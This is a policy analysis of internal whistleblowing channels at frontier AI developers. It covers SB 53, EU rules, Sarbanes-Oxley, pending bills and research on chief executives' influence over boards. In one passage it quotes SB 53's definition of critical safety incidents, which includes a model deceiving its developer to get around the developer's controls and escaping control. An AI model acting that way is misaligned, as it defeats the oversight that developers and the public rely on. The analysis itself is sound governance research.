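Google DeepMind describes a stronger channel than OpenAI's, but outsiders cannot verify most of it. In the 2025 survey, it said that it had a public policy, citing Google's code of conduct, and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. AIWI has a higher standard for a public policy, which includes publishing the investigation procedure, deadlines, appeals process and guarantees of independence.

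According to its survey answers, Google DeepMind lets employees report to a board member or board committee, a dedicated ethics or whistleblowing officer, Legal, HR or an independent third party. It said its channel covers breaches of its public safety framework and credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken. It also claimed the most complete set of deadlines offered: an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30, and a final outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, employees may escalate internally and to regulators or other outside parties.

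If those answers describe the internal policies accurately, an employee can reach a director without asking management to forward her report. The 90-day limit would still be far too long for a release nine days away, so the direct route matters more than the timetable. It isn't clear which board the answers refer to. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose directors oversee a search engine, a cloud business and much else, and they might need time to understand a complaint about a model evaluation.

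AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three, though it covered Google, not its AI laboratory in particular. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. It recommended that the company establish clear decision-making authority and an executive risk officer. An employee might therefore reach a sympathetic recipient quickly and still not know whether that person could do anything before the release.

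OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the survey's strongest available answer on independence, claiming that their whistleblowing functions could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. The survey also didn't ask any company to show who appoints and can dismiss the head of that function, so a company could give this answer sincerely and still leave both powers with the chief executive.

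### Meta

Meta has published a frontier safety framework, but AIWI found no public whistleblowing policy. Meta did not answer the 2025 survey but did answer the 2026 version. The Future of Life Institute called the quality of Meta's policy "reasonable", though it said Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts public criticism of the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways.

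A non-disparagement agreement can weaken an internal reporting channel even if it doesn't stop anyone from using it. Managers have more reason to take a complaint seriously if they know the employee could eventually speak publicly. Other staff may also infer how the company will respond to internal criticism from how it treats a former colleague.

The institute's reviewers gave Meta a D+ for governance and accountability, compared with a B for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and a C- for Google DeepMind. The grades also cover matters such as company structure, so they don't rank the reporting channels alone. Without a published policy, outsiders cannot tell who at Meta would first receive a safety report or how long that person would have to act.

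### xAI

xAI described the weakest channel of the four companies in the 2025 survey. It said it had a reporting policy but kept it private. Employees could report to a manager, Legal, HR or an outside authority, but xAI did not list a board member. It gave no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. The policy allowed anonymous reports without specifying technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and contained none of the detailed provisions against retaliation that the survey asked about.

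The scope of xAI's policy may matter even more. The only concerns xAI said its policy explicitly covered were violations of laws and regulations, while the other three companies also included breaches of their public safety frameworks. An xAI engineer who found that colleagues had ignored the company's own safety rules might therefore have had to show that they had also broken the law. Otherwise, she could have gone to her manager, HR or Legal. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

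xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, and the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for governance and accountability. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting a breached risk threshold to the decision to release a model. xAI (2026) has since addressed the second criticism in part. A new framework, effective from 30 June, commits the company to proceeding with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

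The new framework offers little to an employee who disputes that judgement. xAI lists "Employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a critical incident, alongside internal testing, automated monitoring and public comments on its sister platform, X. It makes "risk owners" responsible for watching for incidents, but the framework's section on incidents doesn't identify them or explain what happens if one of them approved the decision that the employee is challenging. xAI says it will investigate critical incidents and may temporarily shut down a system, which is useful once something has gone wrong, but an employee worried about next week's release needs a way to act earlier.

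xAI may have more in place than it has published. xAI (2025) declared that its previous framework complied with California's AI transparency law, which also sets rules for reporting channels. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known developers that the law covered as of late January 2026. A confidential channel that meets those rules could exist without any mention in the framework, but an engineer considering a job at xAI would have no way to examine it first.

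### Recipients and deadlines compared

The table applies two of the four questions to all five developers. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI rest on the companies' own survey answers from 2025, which are weaker evidence than the published rules at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer | Who receives the report first? | Does the full report arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under the December 2025 policy, a case manager inside the company, after an outside hotline passes the report on. Since 2026, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct must have at least one board member among their recipients. | No fixed deadline. Anthropic promises a prompt investigation, quarterly updates to the board, and prompt notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It doesn't promise the board the full text. |
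| OpenAI | For an escalated safety concern, Compliance. For misconduct, a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or another internal team. | No deadline for safety concerns, and Compliance decides whether a board committee hears of them. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report in 2 business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. |
| Google DeepMind | The employee's choice of several recipients, including a board member or committee, an ethics officer, Legal and HR. | Acknowledgement in 7 days, an update in 30 and an outcome in 90. A report sent straight to a director could arrive sooner. |
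| Meta | No published policy found by AIWI. | No published deadline found. |
| xAI | A manager, Legal or HR, with no board member listed. | No deadline, and no published commitment to send reports to the board. |

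## What laws and public agreements require of these channels

The companies wrote the rules described so far and can change them. Some companies also have legal duties on reporting. The most specific of these come from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, which added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code.

### What SB 53 requires

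California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The term covers a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each month the company must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

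An employee can use the process to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She can also report a breach of the Act's transparency rules, and this option is probably more useful. A large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which covers much the same topics as a frontier safety policy. An engineer who reports that colleagues skipped a test required by the framework is therefore reporting a breach of the law, and she doesn't have to show that anyone would have been hurt. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

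Whether Anthropic's published anonymous channel covers a complaint about the test depends on which document contains the test. The channel covers the company's Responsible Scaling Policy but not its separate compliance framework for SB 53. Anthropic's revenue suggests that it is a large frontier developer, in which case it must also offer an anonymous channel for complaints about the compliance framework. It may have one that it hasn't published.

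Catastrophic risk is harder to show. The statute defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI points out that this excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however large, and might exclude hundreds of deaths that happen at different times. It also worries that employees will stay quiet if they can't calculate whether a danger meets the threshold.

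### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 gives "covered employees" the right to use the anonymous process. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behavior) that leads to injury or property loss. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

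It isn't clear how many people this covers. Under LawAI's broad reading, anyone who works on information security could qualify, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risk. A product manager who notices that the launch schedule leaves no time for biological tests probably wouldn't qualify under either reading.

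Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover still have some protection under Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. That section, which predates SB 53, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. LawAI thinks it probably protects these employees if they report a violation through the internal process, but it isn't certain that their employer must give them access to that process. If the company restricts access to covered employees, it becomes easier to guess who wrote an anonymous report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out.

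Contractors fall outside both laws, although some might persuade a court that they are really employees. This is a serious gap because developers often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. The laws also don't protect outside evaluation companies or employees whose contracts are not under California law, who probably include many of Google DeepMind's staff in London.

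Covered employees can use the internal process if they act in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported. An engineer who correctly uses the channel to report an honest but poorly supported suspicion could lose her job over it and have no claim under SB 53.

Employees who meet that standard have fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees because employers can usually offer another explanation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do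 with it, and the paper comments that almost nobody could prove that the company retaliated. A court can also order temporary relief before a case ends and make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI calls meagre for companies of this size.

### A complaint against the chief executive

Suppose the engineer with nine days before a release uses this process to allege that the chief executive approved the release knowing that nobody had run the biological-weapons tests on the right version of the model. Under SB 53, if a covered employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share the employee's report each quarter "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". The company therefore does not have to send the report to the chief executive, but the other directors still get it.

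When a complaint accuses the chief executive, the rule removes the duty to report it to him but doesn't change who investigates. The head of compliance, who may handle the complaint, works for the chief executive, as do most of the other officers who receive the report. Read literally, the rule doesn't stop any of them from showing it to him. A court might well read the rule more strictly, since excluding him from the formal report achieves little if he can see it informally.

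The exclusion also depends on what the engineer alleges. If she reports only that her colleagues tested the wrong version, the chief executive receives her report along with the other recipients. Employees often don't know who approved what, and if an employee is careful not to accuse anyone without evidence, the chief executive is more likely to see her report.

Timing is a bigger problem in her case. Her first monthly update could arrive three weeks after the October release, and the directors might not see her report for almost three months, until December. Both would be too late to help with the release. LawAI welcomes the quarterly sharing because it gives the board an accurate overview of employees' concerns. SB 53 also has one advantage over Anthropic's policy, which promises the board updates, because it requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses", which most naturally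 means the reports themselves.

An engineer could write to an outside director immediately, but it isn't clear that SB 53 would protect her. The statute protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal agency, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. An outside director isn't an employee, and lawyers could argue about whether one director has authority over an engineer. A developer could settle the question by naming a director as a recipient in its policy.

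Reporting to the Attorney General is legally safer for an employee, and she doesn't have to report internally first. He can sue for a penalty if the company broke its own framework. But SB 53 doesn't give him power to order a delay, and LawAI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. Starting in January 2027, he must publish an annual summary of the reports he has reviewed from covered employees. The summaries should provide some of the data on outcomes that developers haven't published, although they won't cover complaints that stay inside the company.

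### The European rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects more people than SB 53 does. It generally requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel and to designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Google DeepMind's stated deadlines of 7 and 90 days are almost identical, so European law may explain why the company described the most complete timetable in the 2025 survey.

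The directive also protects contractors, former workers, job applicants and directors, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect family members, even though both partners in a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco area. The directive lets workers go straight to a public authority. They can also go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, whereas SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure.

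Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A breach of a company's own safety policy could be evidence of a breach of the Act, but it isn't automatically one. The protection comes from the national laws that implement the directive, so it mostly helps people who work in Europe, and their colleagues elsewhere may lack it even if they work on the same model.

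The requirement of an impartial recipient is a weak safeguard when the complaint is about the chief executive. The directive's preamble calls for independence and no conflicts of interest, but it suggests that smaller companies give the job to someone like a compliance or human resources officer who can report directly to the head of the organisation. This works for a complaint about a warehouse manager, but if the complaint is about the head of the organisation, the officer reports to the person accused, which is the same problem the head of compliance has in California.

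The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how a company should organise itself. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on governance, and Meta refused to sign.

A signatory to that chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing and managing systemic risk. It can meet this commitment by having a board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversee the company's risk processes. A senior executive, who must not also be in charge of research or product development, then monitors those processes. Internal auditors or an equivalent group give the board assurance that the processes work, with outside help where appropriate.

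The separation of monitoring from research matters for Anthropic because Jared Kaplan, whom AIWI identified as the Responsible Scaling Officer in December 2025, was also the company's chief science officer. If he still holds both posts, Anthropic would need someone else to monitor systemic risk under this model, or another way to satisfy the Code. Separating the roles would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when an officer judges complaints about work he runs, but it wouldn't make the monitor independent of the chief executive, who would presumably choose both people.

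The Code is less demanding on whistleblowing. Its indicators of a healthy risk culture include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year, keeping it easy to find, and not retaliating against people who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. It also mentions anonymous surveys of whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns. If companies published the results, they would help outsiders understand why a hotline is hardly used. The Code mentions publishing the whistleblower policy only as one example of how to make it available to staff, so a signatory can keep it internal.

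### Accounting complaints and safety complaints

Since 2002, American companies with listed shares have had to provide a channel for complaints about accounting and auditing, but safety complaints lack a similar one. Congress created the requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 makes the board's audit committee set up procedures for handling these complaints, including confidential, anonymous ones from employees. Every member of the committee must be independent and can take no fees from the company apart from pay for serving on the board. The committee hires the outside auditor and can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense.

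Controlled companies are not exempt from the independence rules for audit committees. Anthropic could put its president on the nominating committee but not on the audit committee. A newly listed company has up to a year to make every audit committee member independent.

If an accountant at Anthropic suspects that the company recorded revenue too early, the law guarantees her an anonymous channel set up by directors who don't work for the chief executive. It guarantees no equivalent channel to an engineer who suspects that her colleagues tested the wrong model. A board could voluntarily open the audit committee's channel to safety complaints. The committee would probably need technical advice, but it already has the power to hire advisers.

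The accounting channel is also imperfect, because the audit committee must establish the procedures but doesn't have to open every complaint itself. At many companies, an employee in the legal or compliance department sees a complaint first. Still, the committee decides how complaints reach it, and it can change the route if management is holding them back.

Separate rules protect people who report securities violations and give them a reason to report outside the company. Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice president, soon after he told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he had reported only internally.

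The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect some internal reports, including those about securities fraud, but an employee normally has only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, a deadline Somers had missed. Dodd-Frank lets a whistleblower sue directly in federal court, allows years to do so and provides for double back pay.

These laws matter to a safety researcher if the company has told investors something false. Suppose Anthropic's prospectus said that the company followed its safety policy, and she had good evidence that it knowingly hadn't. Her complaint might then be about securities law as well as safety. If she told only the Responsible Scaling Officer, she would have no protection under Dodd-Frank. She would be safer if she also told the Commission before her employer retaliated. This incentive to report externally is awkward for companies that want to hear about problems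 first. If her complaint is unrelated to what investors were told, neither law helps her.

### Bills in Congress and the states

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is meant to fix this. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety.

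The bill would also protect reports made only inside the company, so an AI employee would avoid Somers's problem. But it mainly addresses retaliation and wouldn't require developers to send complaints to someone independent. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

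Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, after releasing a broader draft in June. The draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Trahan's office, lists no section on whistleblowers in the July bill. It does list a ban on new state obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and names SB 53 among the laws the ban targets.

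Whistleblower protection isn't one of those three subjects, so the Labor Code sections might remain in force. They would be less useful, though, because much of what they let employees report is a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. If those rules no longer applied, a covered employee would have to meet the harder test of catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law could make up for some of the loss, because it also covers violations of federal law, and the FRONTIER Act would itself require large developers to follow their published frameworks.

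In other respects the bill would do more than SB 53 to stop a dangerous release. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. That could happen well within the engineer's nine days. The summary mentions no right for employees to take complaints to the verifier, and adding one seems like an easy improvement.

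The ban on state rules now looks less likely to pass in its original form. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and take control in January. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress, including through an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy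 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president has no authority to do this.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it has no comparable section on internal reporting channels. The need for one is smaller in New York than it was in California, because New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety, including a danger to a single person. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, which Trahan's office names as another target of the FRONTIER Act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring back a bill to protect AI employees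 who disclose problems. He withdrew an earlier version this year.

Two other California bills deal with outside checks rather than employee complaints. SB 813 proposed independent organisations to assess developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither had passed the legislature by the end of 2025. California's two-year session has since closed, so if either bill did not pass in 2026, it would have to be reintroduced.

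### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

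The remaining promise is to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee will oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams that run them and from the auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

The commitment could get some information to directors without the chief executive filtering it. If an outside auditor discovers that a team tested the wrong version of a model, the auditor reports to the committee. But the commitment doesn't mention complaints from employees. An engineer who finds the same problem between audits has to rely on her own team to report it, and that team may have made the mistake.

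The committee's powers are also vague. Making sure that the company fixes a problem might include delaying a release, but the signatories didn't say so. They also didn't define "independent" in the clause on the committee, which could allow a director who owns a lot of stock or voted for the launch to serve on it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method either, although they plan to meet regularly to set standards. Sarbanes-Oxley gives audit committees much clearer powers, including the power to choose the auditor.

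The accord has no legal force, so a company that never set up the committee would face no penalty under it. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". SB 53 might provide a little indirect enforcement, because it forbids developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that claimed to have an independent safety committee when it had none could be breaking that rule. OpenAI's safety committee commitments have a firmer basis in its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

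## Why chief executives influence who sits on the board

Shareholders, not chief executives, have the legal power to elect directors at most American companies. A trust at Anthropic and a foundation at OpenAI hold much of that power. But shareholders of a public company usually vote on a list drawn up by the existing board, with one nominee for each seat, and those nominees almost always win. A chief executive who influences the list therefore has a large say in who joins the board. Trustees also need to find candidates, so whoever suggests names to them can have similar influence.

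### How a chief executive influences the list

The simplest way for chief executives to influence who sits on the board is to suggest a candidate. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. Ferri, Ou and Wang collected these disclosures for 2010 to 2019 in *Searching for Directors* (2025). Search firms had recommended 42% of the new directors, sitting independent directors 28.9%, chief executives 14.7% and other executives 5.2%.

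Judging by these figures, it is an exaggeration to say that chief executives pick the board, though the share of new directors they recommended is probably higher than the figures show. Companies disclosed who recommended the director for only 5,590 of 20,746 new directors, and some evidence suggests they were less likely to disclose this when the chief executive had made the recommendation.

A board that hires a search firm may still recruit directors with ties to the chief executive. Among the directors whom search firms recommended, 26% already had a direct connection to someone on the board. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all the search firms' recruits, the connection was to the chief executive. Ferri and colleagues also cite earlier research in which more than 80% of new independent directors were within two steps of the board in their professional networks. Frontier AI is a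 small field, so a search for directors who understand it may be even narrower.

A chief executive can also take part in the selection itself. In 2011 Hewlett-Packard's nominating committee let Léo Apotheker, the new chief executive, join a special group searching for directors. According to Ferri and colleagues, the group chose four people with professional ties to him, and investors criticised the board heavily. Stock exchanges now generally require companies to leave nominations to independent directors, though controlled companies are exempt. An independent committee can still ask the chief executive for an opinion of a candidate.

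Founders often have votes as well as influence. Suppose a founder owns 15% of a company's shares, and each of his shares carries ten votes while everyone else's carries one. He has 150 votes for every 85 held by the other shareholders, or about 64% of the total, so he can elect the whole board. A smaller stake also seems to give a chief executive some influence over the board. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a survey of research on boards, describes a study of companies going public. Those whose chief executives had more voting power or longer tenure had more insiders on the board, while those with a reputable venture capital investor had fewer.

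A chief executive who had no say in appointments could still influence directors through what he told them, because directors who hear only good news have little reason to challenge anyone. In 2015 the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. A shareholder later alleged that managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but that board minutes showed no discussion of them.

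Most directors want to keep their seats, which bring pay and prestige. A director can build a reputation as a careful monitor, but Hermalin and Weisbach point out that a reputation for not making trouble for chief executives is also valuable. Which reputation matters more probably depends on who decides whether the director gets another term.

### Why success gives a chief executive more influence

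*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) explains why boards sometimes dismiss chief executives despite this influence. In its model, the directors and the chief executive bargain over who will fill empty seats. His bargaining power comes from how good the directors think he is compared with his likely replacement.

In the model, the directors form a first impression of the chief executive's ability from the company's early results. He and the directors then bargain over his pay and the board's independence. Afterwards the board can assess him more closely, which takes time and effort, and can replace him if it doesn't like what it finds. Less independent directors are more reluctant to make this assessment.

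Suppose a typical replacement would be worth $100 million to the company. After several good years, the directors think there is a 70% chance that their chief executive is excellent and worth $160 million, and a 30% chance that he has been lucky and is worth $60 million. On average he is worth $130 million. If the directors investigated and found that he had been lucky, they would gain $40 million by replacing him, so an investigation is worth $12 million on average (30% of $40 million).

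Suppose an investigation would cost independent directors the equivalent of $5 million in effort and unpleasantness, but would cost the chief executive's friends $15 million, so that only the independent directors would investigate. The chief executive then threatens to leave unless two friends join the board, which would create a majority against investigating. The directors would give up an investigation worth $7 million after costs if they agreed, but would be $30 million worse off if he left, so they give his friends the seats.

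After several bad years, the directors might reverse their estimate of the odds. The chief executive would then be worth $90 million on average, less than a replacement, so threatening to leave would give him no bargaining power.

The directors in this example, who are neither weak nor corrupt, give up some oversight because they reasonably think the chief executive is worth keeping, and they may be right. The model also predicts that a board becomes less independent the longer a chief executive stays, and that companies add independent directors after poor results. Hermalin and Weisbach found strong evidence for both predictions in their survey, although they were assessing their own model.

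Directors of AI developers are likely to judge a chief executive largely by revenue, investment and technical progress. Under the model, he would then have the most influence over appointments when the company's AI systems were selling well and improving quickly, which is also when they may be approaching dangerous capabilities. The directors could not tell from his commercial record whether he was handling those dangers properly.

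### What happens when the chief executive takes part

In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) tested whether a chief executive's involvement changes who joins the board. They used American data from the mid-1990s, when chief executives could still sit on nominating committees. They counted the chief executive as involved if he sat on the committee or the company had none.

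Companies whose chief executive was involved in choosing directors appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, people who don't work for the company but have a conflict of interest, such as its lawyers. When these companies did appoint an independent director, the stock market reacted less favourably than it did at other companies. Investors may have doubted that the new director was really independent. The study can't establish that the chief executive's involvement caused these differences, because a powerful chief executive might get both a seat on the nominating committee and a friendly board.

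In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) studied what directors do once they are on the board, using companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 1996 to 2010. For each company, they calculated co-option, the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. Co-option averaged 47%, even though 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition.

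They then asked whether boards dismissed chief executives after poor share returns. At a board with average co-option, a poor return made dismissal clearly more likely. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, at about 0.79, the link between returns and dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay, without a correspondingly stronger link between pay and performance. The usual measure of independence explained little of this. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive seemed to monitor him more closely than those who joined later.

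The dismissal result is weaker than it sounds. Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as a dismissal. This method includes a chief executive who left at 52 for a better job and misses one whom the board fired at 63. Their main analysis also covers only companies that had at least one such departure. It measures how closely dismissals followed share prices, so it doesn't show how boards responded to safety problems, which may not affect the share price for years.

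Co-option is also a poor measure of the chief executive's influence over the board at founder-led companies. The date of a director's appointment matters mainly because it suggests who chose the director. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since it began, so every other director who joined later counts as co-opted, including any whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose against his wishes.

### Whether independent nominating committees helped

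After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the main American exchanges required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to give them control of nominations. Researchers disagree somewhat about what followed.

Guo and Masulis compared companies that had to change their boards with those that already complied. The companies that had to change became more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Making the nominating committee fully independent had this effect even where the board already had an independent majority, and the effect was larger where the chief executive had previously sat on the committee.

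Coles and colleagues used the same reforms to make nearly the opposite point. Companies without enough independent directors had to appoint new ones. This increased co-option, because the new directors joined after the chief executive. The results were largely consistent with their finding that co-option weakens monitoring.

Both could be partly right. A new independent director may be a weaker monitor if the chief executive suggested her than if he had no part in the search. The study by Guo and Masulis is more directly relevant to board design because it tests a rule about who nominates directors.

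The reforms didn't end chief executives' influence. Ferri and colleagues found that executives had recommended 20% of new directors, even after independent nominations had become the norm. These directors attracted more opposition in later shareholder votes than those recommended by independent directors, which may mean that they sided with management more often. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023), an earlier draft of the research, found that directors recommended by chief executives had not attracted unusual opposition on other boards. That makes it less likely that they were deferential in general, and more likely that they behaved differently towards the person who had recommended them.

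In their survey, Hermalin and Weisbach found no reliable relationship between a board's independence and a company's profitability, but they did find that independence affected rare decisions such as replacing a chief executive. Overruling a chief executive on a dangerous release would also be a rare decision, so the results on profitability shouldn't count for much here.

### The case for giving the chief executive a say

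A chief executive often knows better than anyone which skills the board lacks. If none of the directors understands computer security, he will probably notice when he tries to explain a break-in to them. He may also know good candidates whom nobody else on the board has met.

The evidence that chief executives recommend better directors is weak. Ferri and colleagues found that directors recommended by chief executives had no more executive experience than those recommended by independent directors, had less board experience, and got no better response from investors when they were appointed. But these measures might miss the value of a specialist. A biosecurity researcher who had never run a company would look inexperienced in this data but could still be the person an AI developer needed.

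Another argument is that a chief executive will tell a hostile board less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, describes a trade-off. The more a chief executive tells the directors, the better they can advise him, but the more easily they can find fault, so shareholders may sometimes do better with a friendlier board. This result is theoretical and assumes that directors depend on the chief executive for information, so the argument is weaker if employees and outside auditors can report directly to the board.

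A divided board may also act slowly. Directors who distrust the chief executive, or each other, could spend weeks arguing over a decision that an agreeable board would make in an afternoon, though none of the studies above measures this. When a safety complaint concerns a release, the effect of delay depends on whether the release needs the board's approval. A slow board holds the release back if it does, but helps the chief executive if the release goes ahead unless the board objects.

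These are good reasons for directors to ask the chief executive what the board needs, and even to suggest candidates, but much weaker reasons to let him vote on the candidates or decide whether a director who has opposed him gets another term.

### How Delaware courts judge independence

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts often have to decide whether a director is independent of a particular person. The question usually comes up when a shareholder wants to sue an executive on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether the company should sue, so the shareholder has to give reasons to doubt the impartiality of at least half the directors.

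Courts consider more than money when they decide whether a director is independent. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), shareholders accused Larry Ellison, the chief executive of the software company Oracle, and other directors of trading on inside information. Oracle asked two new directors, both professors at Stanford University, to investigate, and they recommended dropping the case. Neither investigator depended on Ellison for a living. But one of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the investigators, another accused director was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it money and discussed giving more.

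The judge held that the two professors had not proved their independence, because people can find it hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of their institution even when they have no money at stake. He let the case continue. His ruling concerned only whether the professors were independent enough to judge the accused, who later won.

The outcomes depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof. In *Oracle* the investigators had to show that they were independent, because they were asking the court to end the case. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004) a shareholder had to raise doubts about the independence of directors who were friends of Martha Stewart, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that moving in the same social circles and having a business friendship were not enough.

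In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the case about Blue Bell's listeria outbreak, one director had reason to be grateful to the family of the chief executive, Paul Kruse. He had started as an assistant to Kruse's father and risen to chief financial officer, and the family had led a campaign that raised money for a college building named after him. The trial court considered him independent, partly because he had once voted against Kruse on who should chair the board. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that someone who owed his career to the Kruse family would find it much harder to sue Kruse than to vote against him on a question of governance.

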